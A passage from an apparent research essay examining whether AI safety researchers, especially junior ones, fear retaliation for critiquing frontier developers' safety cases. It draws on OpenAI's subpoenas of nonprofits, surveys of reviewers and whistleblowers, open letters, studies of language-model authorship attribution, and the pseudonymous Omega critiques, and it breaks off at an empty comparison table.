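Kwon replied that subpoenas were a routine way to find out who was funding an organisation that had inserted itself into the case. He said that the process server had telephoned Calvin beforehand, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also published the list of demands, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Several of them concern Musk, but another is for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon called this standard language that lawyers on both sides would expect to negotiate down.

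The text supports Calvin on how much OpenAI asked for, but does not settle why it asked. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, argued that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing a brief, and that at least three of the other groups OpenAI subpoenaed had not filed one. They had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups. The journalist Timothy Lee offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. A magistrate judge did restrain OpenAI in the same litigation, but *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) describes a ruling about evidence on Musk's bid for the company, not about whether OpenAI should have pursued Encode.

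The motive for a subpoena makes little difference to the burden on its recipient. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, cites an NBC News count of at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the organisation because of the publicity.

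Johnston also said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to. Such demands can affect people who were never subpoenaed. A researcher might tell a nonprofit in confidence that a safety case omits an important test, then learn that a court may order the nonprofit to hand over the messages. Encode objected to the demand and refused to produce its private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon says the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges. A group with less legal help might have complied.

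OpenAI's critics in these cases were arguing about the company's structure and about legislation. No safety case was involved.

### Public attack

The attacks of September 2026 were more closely related to safety-case review because METR was one of the targets. On 8 September, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about AI that went viral. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Critics of the safety movement responded in large numbers.

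In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets through AI-assisted keyword searches. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks and sorted their posts into nine themes, including criticism of METR. Posts on all nine themes increased sharply right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry funds. Others belonged to commentators with no known link to the industry.

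OpenAI had subpoenaed Johnston, and he chose which accounts to study, so his sample cannot show what share of the hostility came from people with industry ties. The sudden rise after a huge news story could also have come from thousands of people being annoyed at the same time. His case for an organised effort rests on the connections between the accounts, and a later investigation strengthened it. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was marked as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group with links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other posts were linked to Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend over $100 million on Republican candidates in the midterm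 elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that Amodei's plan would burden small competitors with compliance costs and hand oversight of AI to a like-minded clique. Someone could sincerely hold that view without being paid to promote it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR more directly, calling it Anthropic's favoured evaluator. It also objects to the METR chief executive's views on immigration and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither objection addresses whether METR was right about the survey of 16 Anthropic employees, or about anything else in its reviews.

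Johnston thinks Amodei's essay prompted the attacks on METR, because it would have given groups like METR more power. No particular METR verdict seems to have prompted them. METR can probably withstand a month of attacks on social media, but a doctoral student who signs a critique might find that such attacks are the first thing a future employer reads about them.

### Working out the expected cost

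A researcher deciding whether to publish has to weigh how likely these harms are as well as how bad they would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

*expected cost = chance of being identified × chance of retaliation if identified × size of the loss*

The numbers below are invented. Anyone who signs a critique will be identified, so the first term is 1. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 5% and losses are measured in years of the person's own income.

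- A junior researcher who would lose three years' income, because no developer would hire them, has an expected cost of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 years, or about eight weeks' pay.
- A senior researcher who would lose half a year's income before finding another post has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 years, or about nine days' pay.
- A senior researcher at a developer who would also forfeit unvested equity worth four years' income has an expected cost of 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225 years, or nearly twelve weeks' pay.

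Without equity, the junior researcher has six times as much to lose as the senior one, but with equity the senior has 1.5 times as much to lose as the junior. The senior has more to lose once the unvested equity is worth more than two and a half years' income. The junior's expected loss would again be larger if their chance of retaliation were above 7.5% while the senior's stayed at 5%, which is quite possible if companies find unknown people easier to punish.

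A critic's equity is at risk only if their own employer retaliates. A senior academic has no equity to lose, and a developer cannot cancel the shares of someone who works for its rival. Senior researchers are therefore in very different positions when they criticize a developer.

Publishing anonymously lowers the chance of retaliation. If there were a one-in-five chance that somebody would identify the critic, the junior researcher's expected cost would fall from eight weeks' pay to about eleven days' pay, assuming exposure did not make the retaliation worse.

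The formula leaves out costs that are certain, such as the equity that Kokotajlo gave up or a lawyer's fees for answering a subpoena, and these have to be added. Its average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be. Most people with no savings would rather lose eight weeks' pay for sure than take a 5% chance of losing three years' pay.

People also disagree about the size of the loss. When OpenAI's subpoenas became public, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, criticised them under his own name and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". If a whole career means ten years' income, even a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about five weeks' pay. Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund, which suggests that some critics would lose much less than they expect.

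### Why nobody knows the real chance of retaliation

The 5% in these examples could be far too high or far too low. Refusals to hire are harder to count than dismissals and subpoenas because they usually leave no record beyond a polite rejection email.

Suppose a developer hires 2% of qualified applicants. An applicant who has published a critique of its safety case would have a 98% chance of rejection even if nobody at the company minded the critique, and a 100% chance if the company secretly refused to hire critics. A single rejection is therefore very weak evidence that the company excludes critics.

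Even if a company turned down a hundred critics who applied for jobs, it could plausibly blame bad luck. If it held nothing against them, it would hire about two on average, but there would still be a 13% chance that it hired none. In practice, nobody has a list of a hundred critics who applied to the same developer, and the most worried critics may not apply at all.

The person who makes the decision may not know the reason either. A manager who disliked the critique's tone might later find the applicant "not quite the right fit" and sincerely believe another candidate was stronger.

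This makes it easy for researchers to overestimate the risk of retaliation. Aschenbrenner's case is well known in the field, while critics who published and were later hired have no retaliation to report. Some critics who are rejected for a job will blame a critique that the hiring manager never read.

Researchers can also underestimate the risk of retaliation. If developers quietly passed over critics for jobs, the critics would mostly blame competition and tell younger colleagues that speaking up had done them no harm. Developers hold application records that would help show whether this is happening, but a recruiter who marked someone down for a critique would have little reason to record that.

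## Who fears retaliation, and whether junior researchers fear it more

Some employees of AI companies expect trouble if they raise concerns, and about a third of machine-learning reviewers worry about being identified. There is much less evidence that junior researchers are more afraid than senior ones. No published survey or interview study appears to have measured fear of criticising a safety case, so the available figures all concern similar activities, such as peer reviewing and whistleblowing. Peer reviewers seldom criticise their own employer's technical arguments, and whistleblowers usually challenge their employer over hidden facts rather than bad reasoning.

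### What people say they fear

The closest evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One interviewee expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another was unsure of the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them.

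Subtle consequences might mean a duller project or a slower promotion, and an employee would struggle to prove that either was retaliation. But the prediction comes from one person, and AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how many agreed. Employees willing to talk to a whistleblowing group may also be more worried than their colleagues. Some interviewees suspected that a report would achieve nothing, which is a reason to keep quiet even if the company never retaliates.

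AIWI has since tried to collect numbers through an anonymous survey, which was open in June 2026 to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It covered what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how companies handle the concerns they hear. AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published one. Because the survey is about speaking up in general, even good results would only partly answer the question about safety cases.

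Fear of retaliation is hard to survey because people who feel it have reason not to answer. AIWI made every question optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. This protects respondents, but if the most nervous skip questions about themselves, researchers won't be able to compare them with their colleagues. To keep out impostors without learning who anyone is, AIWI asks for trivia that only insiders would know. Nervous employees may well notice that it promises "no metadata collection" but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey.

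Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees answer such a survey, and 60 of them say they fear retaliation. That is 30% of respondents, but the share of all employees could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 800 are afraid, to 86%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

Engineers outside the frontier developers describe similar problems. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily name risks in the systems they built, such as unfair automated decisions, but many felt unable to add safeguards. Alessia Vlasceanu, the lead researcher, said they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". They also described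 deadline pressure, box-ticking and rewards for speed. An engineer might therefore ignore a weak safety argument because nobody would give them time to fix it. The university does not say how many engineers Vlasceanu interviewed, and her team plans a larger survey.

Staff may hold back even from a reviewer their own company has invited. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests several reasons, though these are arguments rather than findings about AI companies. Employees may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. They may collectively distort their answers if they all gain from a product launch or a higher company valuation. And a record that the company knew of a danger and did too little could later support a negligence suit. An employee might give a reviewer the same softened answer to protect the value of their shares as they would out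 of fear of retaliation.

Insiders have often shared concerns with people who kept their names private. In 2024, TIME reported on a study by the firm Gladstone that relayed private worries from employees of AI companies without naming them or their employers. More recently, AIWI collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. It compared them with six named whistleblowers whose cases spanned several years, and concluded that anonymous reporting was far outpacing public disclosure. That may be right, but AIWI selected these 22 cases from more than 70, so the ratio partly reflects which cases it chose.

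Fear of retaliation can silence outsiders too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) cites a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Such counts are rare, and this one relies on the researchers' own explanations and concerns a social network rather than a safety case. But it suggests that fear of a lawsuit can end a project before there is anything to publish.

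### Reviewers who worry about being identified

The largest relevant survey is about peer review. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, received 2,385 completed responses from people involved in major machine-learning conferences. In August 2025, the organisers of one such conference, ICLR, emailed the survey to that year's authors, reviewers and organisers. About 40% of respondents were PhD students, 25% were professors and 20% worked in industry.

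Reviewers at these conferences are anonymous, but some conferences publish the reviews, so rejected authors and everyone else can search them for clues to the reviewer's identity. When Rao and colleagues surveyed reviewers, about 35% agreed that they were afraid of being identified when a conference might publish their review, and 45% disagreed.

Rao and colleagues then compared career stages, using 1,799 responses, and found no apparent relationship between seniority and fear of being identified. This is the best available evidence against the idea that juniors are more afraid, but the question didn't cover the chance of retaliation or the size of the loss, and juniors may differ from seniors on either. A student and a professor might be equally worried that an author will recognise their writing style, while the student expects to lose a job over it and the professor expects an awkward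 conversation. The survey was also voluntary, so people with strong views on open reviewing may be overrepresented.

Some conferences let anyone comment publicly on a paper, which is closer to a public critique than reviewing is. Rao and colleagues also asked how comfortable people were doing this when they were neither an author nor a reviewer. Only 24% were comfortable commenting under their own name, 44% commented only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. People comfortable using their own name were also much less afraid of being identified as reviewers.

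In 2013, when ICLR allowed only signed comments, Soergel and colleagues found that 45% of survey respondents commented happily, 15% commented despite discomfort and 40% withheld their comments. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have become warier of signing, perhaps because they can now comment anonymously. If so, some of the 44% might sign if they had to, and others would say nothing. Many people also dislike commenting in public for reasons largely unrelated to retaliation, such as the chance of being wrong in front of their whole field.

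Fear changes what a minority of reviewers write. Among those who strongly agreed that they were afraid of being identified, about 26% said they were less critical when their reviews might become public, about 17% said they were more critical, and more than half reported no change. Across all reviewers, 6% became less critical and 12% became more critical. Some who changed their reviews mentioned retaliation or damage to their reputation, while others wanted to avoid public fights or to write something useful for more readers.

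### Whistleblowers who went ahead

Whistleblowers risk retaliation from their own employers, as a developer's staff would if they criticised its safety case. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries.

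Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers. It was absent in five cases and unclear in the other 12, so Beri and Baker put the share discouraged at 43% to 83%. The ranges for other deterrents were similar, at 40% to 83% for doubt that anyone would act on the report and 47% to 77% for social pressure. Fear of retaliation was therefore common, but the data do not show that it was the main deterrent.

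The worry was often justified. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 faced retaliation, most often harassment. Between 13 and 17 suffered damage to their careers, while between five and nine did better afterwards. Outcomes also varied widely among the six named whistleblowers AIWI followed. Three founded organisations, and one still works for the company they reported. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

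Only four (13%) of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to stress, which makes it hard to plan, and partly to their sampling, because whistleblowers who are publicly identified are more likely to become famous. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would want anonymity.

The dataset doesn't show whether juniors were more afraid to speak up, because nobody knows how many people at each rank knew about the wrongdoing in its 30 cases. The average whistleblower was 45, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Suppose 100 people know about wrongdoing, and 80 of them are mid-level or above. If everyone has the same 5% chance of speaking up, there will be five whistleblowers on average, and four will be mid-level or above. That is also 80%, even though juniors are no more reluctant than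 anyone else. If only 50 of the 100 were mid-level or above, the same 80% would mean that they were four times as likely as juniors to speak up. Beri and Baker think executives may be so common among the whistleblowers because they see the most information.

Students can read a published safety case as easily as directors can, so the absence of critiques by students working alone is stronger evidence of fear than it would be if only senior researchers had access. But a lack of time and experience could also explain it.

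As with the published critiques, the sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem, which statisticians call selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but the information was too sparse to release. Those colleagues were probably more afraid on average, but some may have seen nothing wrong or profited from what was happening, so they shouldn't all be counted as frightened.

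### What juniors and seniors stand to lose

Junior researchers have good reasons to fear retaliation. A doctoral student may have only two or three people who can write a convincing reference, and one of them may collaborate with the developer. A foreign employee whose visa depends on their job could lose the right to stay in the country along with their salary. Someone looking for a first job has no work record to counter a rumour that they are difficult. Transformer describes how young AI safety researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field, which means the people who read a newcomer's critique may also decide whether to hire or fund them.

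Senior people have different things to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement, he risked shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. A professor who upsets a developer may lose access to models that several students need for their theses. A manager's team may lose some of its budget, so the manager might keep quiet to protect the team.

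Senior researchers are also better protected. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher with offers like that is unlikely to be out of work for long, unless the critique itself deters companies from making them.

Some senior people have said they fear retaliation. After OpenAI subpoenaed its nonprofit critics in 2025, leaders of such groups asked for anonymity when they spoke to TechCrunch for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Joshua Achiam feared for his career when he criticised the subpoenas, but he still worked at OpenAI the following July, when he signed an open letter as an employee. He may have overestimated the danger, or his seniority may have protected him.

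The strongest statement that rank matters comes from the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent group that studies how research teams reason. In April 2026, it invited junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research to take a four-minute survey. The institute wrote in the invitation that organisational psychology research points to rank as the strongest predictor of whether employees speak up. Its example was a junior researcher who does not want to look naive in front of someone whose papers they studied at university.

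The institute does not appear to have published results. Its survey covered junior and mid-level staff, so it could not show whether senior staff are less afraid. The institute also told respondents what it expected to find before they answered. Fear of looking naive is also different from fear of retaliation. A researcher who is embarrassed to question a famous colleague in a meeting might feel safe criticising another organisation's safety case from home.

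The claim that junior researchers fear retaliation more is based mostly on reasoning about what they could lose. That reasoning is plausible, particularly for people on visas or looking for a first job. But the one large survey to compare career stages found no difference, though its question left out much of what would make a junior researcher afraid. Whether someone still works for the company may matter more than their rank.

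### Who signs open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, known as "Right to Warn", asking for the freedom to criticise their companies over risks. According to The Hill, six of them signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, AIWI lists only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as a current employee. Daniel Ziegler, one of the named former employees, was working at Anthropic in 2025, so the letter did not shut him out of the industry.

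In 2026, a much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The list had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, when a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy in *Pacing the Frontier*. A smaller share withheld their names than in 2024, and a far smaller share than in a protest Eos described by US National Science Foundation staff against the Trump administration.

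| Statement | Signatories | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| National Science Foundation protest | 149 | 101 | 68% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

"Pacing the Frontier" was about as safe to sign as an open letter can be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi's commentary on the letter, quotes an OpenAI statement that the world will need to pace AI if development accelerates enough. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their company, unlike the scientists at the National Science Foundation, who were defying the government they worked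 for.

But approval from the top of a company does not persuade everyone to sign openly. Nearly a quarter of the signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names. They did not have to explain why, but some may have feared a future employer's reaction or abuse from strangers, and others may keep their politics private.

The list doesn't show whether those people were mostly junior, because the anonymous entries give an employer but no job title, and many of the named ones give no title either. Some named signatories, including Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Sam Bowman, Evan Hubinger and Ziegler of Anthropic, have written or reviewed safety arguments. Their willingness to sign a statement about the industry's future is weak evidence of whether they would have criticised an employer's safety case without being asked.

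Jacob Coxon also signed by name, as an Anthropic employee. When he resigned six weeks later, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". Neither company responded to NPR's request for comment (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). Coxon told NPR that he had seen how fast AI was improving while nobody yet knew how to control it safely.

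His colleagues' reaction is some of the best evidence that people at AI companies say more in private than in public. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and added, "It's just public-facing now," according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. About a dozen unnamed employees of several companies told the reporters about similar private conversations.

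Others soon spoke up under their own names. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called on AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, called it "a bit of a dam break". But Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had signed the July letter by name, so they were already more willing than some of their colleagues to go public. Their statements do not show that people who were too afraid to go public in July had lost their fear by September.

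Leahy thought people had kept quiet because they were scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". That is a fear of losing colleagues' respect, not of being fired, and it can fade quickly once respected people say the same thing. Fear of an employer may fade more slowly. If speaking out harms Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch, the harm could take years to become visible.

### Whether a general warning is safer than a specific objection

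An employee who says that a test in the company's safety case was too short may be taking a greater risk than one who warns that AI could kill everyone, even though the warning is far more alarming. Amodei and Altman have both warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and Amodei's essay after Coxon's resignation called for a slower pace, so a general warning from their staff supports what they say in public. An employee who objects to a safety case is saying that the company has published a bad argument, that identifiable colleagues wrote it, and perhaps that a launch should wait.

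An employee's critique of a safety case may also create a legal problem for the company. If the employee has explained in writing why the safety argument fails and the model later causes harm, a claimant's lawyers will ask why the company went ahead. A general warning about AI would be much less useful to them.

Confidentiality makes specific criticism riskier too. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the "Right to Warn" signatories for accusing their companies of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Some of them may have known exactly which tests or decisions worried them. They may have kept the letter vague because details would have exposed them to legal action, but outsiders cannot check their claims without those details.

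But general warnings carry risks too. Coxon's posts led members of Congress to call for investigations while both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. By contrast, few people would read a technical note about one step of a safety argument, and the company might even welcome it.

For a current employee, joining hundreds of colleagues in a general warning is probably safer than being the sole author of an uninvited critique of the company's safety case. Nobody can easily punish 867 named people, many of them senior, for signing a letter that their own executives signed. For an academic, the critique may be safer. Finding a flaw in a published argument is ordinary scholarly work, and a developer that retaliated for it would look petty. If a professor instead calls the company reckless, the company may find it easier to dismiss them as an activist.

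## What anonymity protects and what it costs

A researcher with a specific objection to a safety case can publish that objection anonymously. This protects them only if nobody works out who wrote it, and the developer's managers, who may have the most reason to try, also know best who is likely to have written it. Even if the critic is never identified, readers know less about whether to trust them, and the critic gets no credit.

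### How an unsigned critique gives its author away

An unsigned post can still contain clues to who wrote it. If it claims that a developer ran its deception tests ten times and published only the most reassuring run, the writer knew about the other nine, which may narrow the suspects to a single team. Distinctive phrases that also appear in someone's old memos narrow them further, as does posting the night after an argument in a meeting. Even a post with no inside facts requires an understanding of the subject, and very few people may have that on some technical questions.

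These clues add up quickly. Suppose 15 people saw a passage that the developer redacted from its risk report, and an anonymous critique mentions something in it. With no other information, each of the 15 has a 1 in 15 chance of being the author, or about 7%. The company then compares the critique with their past writing and finds that the style fits one engineer ten times better than it fits each of the others. The engineer now has ten shares of suspicion and the other 14 people have one share each:

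*chance that the engineer wrote it = 10 ÷ (10 + 14) ≈ 42%*

If the engineer had also made the same point in a meeting that week, and this made them another five times as likely to have written the critique, they would have 50 shares and the chance that they were the author would rise to 50 ÷ 64, or 78%. This assumes the two clues are unrelated.

An employer doesn't need proof to leave an engineer off the next project, so even a 42% chance that the engineer wrote the critique could do harm. At 42%, the engineer probably didn't write it. A critic who uses a fact known to 15 people also puts 14 colleagues at risk.

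If the critic had used only the published report, and 3,000 people had read it closely enough to write the critique, the same match in style would mean the chance that the engineer wrote it was 10 ÷ (10 + 2,999), or about 0.3%. In practice a company wouldn't suspect all 3,000 equally, and would probably start with its own staff who had complained. If only 100 people had the expertise to write the critique, the chance would be 9%, which is uncomfortable but much lower than 42%.

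### How well people and machines can identify a writer

People are not very good at guessing who wrote an anonymous paper. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) asked reviewers at three software and programming conferences to guess who wrote the papers they were reviewing. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than other reviewers but were no more likely to be right.

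Machines were doing better by 2022. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that used only a paper's text and the names in its bibliography. It correctly attributed up to 73% of papers in tests with as many as 2,000 possible authors.

Language models have since made identification cheap. The most relevant test, in *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026), used peer reviews, which resemble critiques of safety cases because in both an expert criticizes someone else's technical argument. Wang and Luo removed the names from 298 signed reviews on F1000, a publishing platform. Their system then had to find each reviewer's own paper among a median of 414 candidates from the same broad research area. It ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the final ranking, that rose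 to 56.4%, at a cost of about 48 cents a review.

The content of the reviews identified the reviewers slightly better than their writing style did. The system ranked the right paper first for 28.9% of reviews using content alone and 24.8% using style alone. Wang and Luo also had an AI model paraphrase the reviews heavily into neutral academic English. This removed about 60% of the identifying information in the style but only about 3% of that in the content, and the system still ranked the right paper first for 20.5% of reviews. A critic who asks a chatbot to disguise their prose is therefore hiding mainly the weaker clue. If the chatbot belongs to the developer they are criticising, they are also sending the draft to that developer.

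Success rates may be lower for anonymous critiques of safety cases. The F1000 reviewers signed their reviews, so they had no reason to disguise themselves, and the right paper was always among the candidates. F1000 also covers many disciplines, and two biologists with different specialities are easier to tell apart than two researchers who both study scheming.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested something closer to that harder case. They gave language models only a paper's title and abstract, and five possible authors who worked on similar topics. The best model chose the right author 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty human researchers scored 11% on the same kind of task. Because that is worse than chance, the comparison with humans probably makes the model look better than it is.

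Little-known authors were hardly safer from identification than well-known ones. When the model narrowed the five candidates to about two, it kept the true author 54% of the time if that person was the paper's most published author, and 52% if they were the least published. Both rates are only modestly better than the 40% expected from drawing two names at random.

A developer may need less help from a model than these researchers did, because it may have years of a suspect's memos and chat messages and a log of who opened the document.

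### What readers can check without a name

Some criticisms are equally good whoever makes them. Anyone can look up what happened to Knight Capital and decide whether it damages DeepMind's argument, so readers would have lost nothing if the reviewers had left that objection unsigned.

An unsigned critique might even get a fairer reading. Academic journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers because reviewers may otherwise favour famous people and institutions. A developer's staff might take an objection more seriously if they don't know it came from a second-year student.

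Readers can't check claims about unpublished tests for themselves. When they accept METR's judgement of Anthropic's private results, they rely on METR's reputation. If an anonymous post made a similar judgement, readers couldn't tell whether its author had seen the results, misunderstood them or made them up. A critic can sometimes avoid this problem by publishing a test that others can run. For example, an engineer who knows that a model fails a certain kind of task could publish a set of those tasks, provided the public can use the model and the tasks aren't confidential.

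Anonymity also hides conflicts of interest. A gap in a safety case's logic is real even if the anonymous critic who found it works for a rival developer, but that critic chose where to look. Ten accurate critiques of one company and none of its competitor could persuade readers that the first company is more careless, when the critics had never examined the second. Readers could allow for that if they knew who employed or funded the critics.

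### The dispute over Omega

In 2023, a pseudonymous group called Omega began publishing *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. The series covered organisations that received more than $10 million a year. It began with Redwood Research, the nonprofit that later published Ryan Greenblatt's argument for risk reports, followed by Conjecture, a venture-funded start-up. Neither was a frontier developer defending a safety case. Omega left out OpenAI because others had already criticised it, and planned a critique of Anthropic that does not seem to have appeared. The dispute over the series is therefore evidence of how a research community treats anonymous critics, but only weak evidence of how a frontier developer would treat them.

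According to Omega, two technical safety researchers, one senior and one junior, wrote the Redwood post with others who knew the San Francisco Bay Area community. They wrote that signing it would be "professionally unwise". Omega later commented that the group was giving up credit for its work to protect itself against retaliation. Omega also said it had started the series because people mostly criticised these organisations in private conversations that junior researchers never heard, so newcomers chose where to work based on funding and publicity.

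Omega took some care to be fair. It showed Redwood a draft before publication and warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain, though it didn't say what they might gain.

Outsiders could check only some of the claims in the posts. Omega argued that Redwood should have expected one of its projects to fail, because machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems. Readers could look up that history. One commenter also caught a mistake about public facts, pointing out that OpenAI had received a larger grant than Omega's account of Redwood's funding allowed for. But outsiders couldn't check Omega's claim that much of Redwood's unpublished research seemed to be of relatively low quality.

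Readers had more trouble checking the Conjecture post. Omega reported that Conjecture had described itself to investors as more focused on products than it had told effective altruists. When a commenter challenged this, Omega replied that its sources were confidential and that readers could reasonably discount the claim. Another reader couldn't judge whether Conjecture had harmed the cause of AI safety among British policymakers, because the writers, their sources and the policymakers were all unnamed. Saying that a member had seen something firsthand would have made a claim more believable, but Omega explained that its members often couldn't say so because it might reveal who they were.

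*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the series, accused Omega of mixing facts with "gossip and slander". It demanded that Omega immediately disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and it asked the community to agree on principles for anonymous criticism. It appealed to a "right to face one's accuser".

This reply was also anonymous. Its writer said only that they had no role at Redwood, Conjecture or Anthropic, did not fund them and were not close to their staff. One commenter noticed that the writer had apparently created a throwaway account to criticise a pseudonymous one, and took this as a sign that fear of speaking openly was greater than expected. The writer saw no inconsistency, because they objected to anonymity without any verification and were willing to be verified. They added that somebody acting in bad faith would behave much as Omega had.

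Meeting the demand for full disclosure would have defeated the purpose of the pseudonym. In a field this small, a senior safety researcher's employer, funder and past affiliations are almost enough to identify them. But the worry behind the demand was reasonable. If one of Omega's authors had been competing with Redwood for the same grants, readers should have known. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* also suggested a better remedy, in which a small panel of trusted people from different organisations would check hidden authors' credentials, funding and biases. No such panel appears to have examined Omega.

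The appeal to a right to face one's accuser is also more convincing for some criticisms than others. Omega had questioned the character of Conjecture's chief executive, and someone in that position has a strong claim to know who the critic is. But a developer can fix a logical gap in its safety case without knowing who found it.

### How Omega said it was treated

Omega was pleased with the response to its first post. Its non-technical author said writing anonymously had improved the work because they worried less about their reputation, but was sad that nobody would recognise it.

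The second post got a harsher reception. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it’s reception*, the same author wrote that the criticism was much stronger than expected and that they had taken it hard. They felt that some commenters suspected Omega of trying to mislead people, and thought commenters might have phrased things differently if the authors had used their names. That is plausible, but the second post also made stronger accusations on thinner public evidence, so a signed version might have annoyed people too.

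Anonymity made the work harder. The Redwood post took at least 50 hours and the Conjecture post took many weekends. Omega wanted another technical contributor, but that person would have had to work unpaid, accept no credit and be someone the members could trust with their identities.

Omega published two critiques and an introduction to the series, then announced a short break. In October 2024, a commenter claimed that Omega had stopped partly because people assumed bad faith. The claim was second-hand, and Omega's own complaints about time and staffing suggest other reasons. Several readers had encouraged Omega to continue, including one who disagreed strongly with both critiques but offered to help with future ones.

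The commenter was replying to *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (Elmore, 2024), which argued that effective altruists give critics too much respect and ignore how criticism takes up its targets' time and lowers their morale. The argument is especially strong against anonymous critics, who risk less of their reputation if they are wrong, while the target still has to answer. Omega's defence, that an organisation with $10 million and more than 20 staff could easily spare the effort, applies even more strongly to a frontier developer.

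None of this amounts to retaliation by Redwood or Conjecture. Omega complained about hostile comments and about how little Conjecture engaged with its post. It is unclear whether the pseudonym prevented anything worse.

### Four ways to publish a critique

A critic who doesn't want to sign alone can, for example, stay anonymous and have a named editor vouch for them, or sign jointly with other people.

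| Form | Protection | Credibility | Right of reply | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
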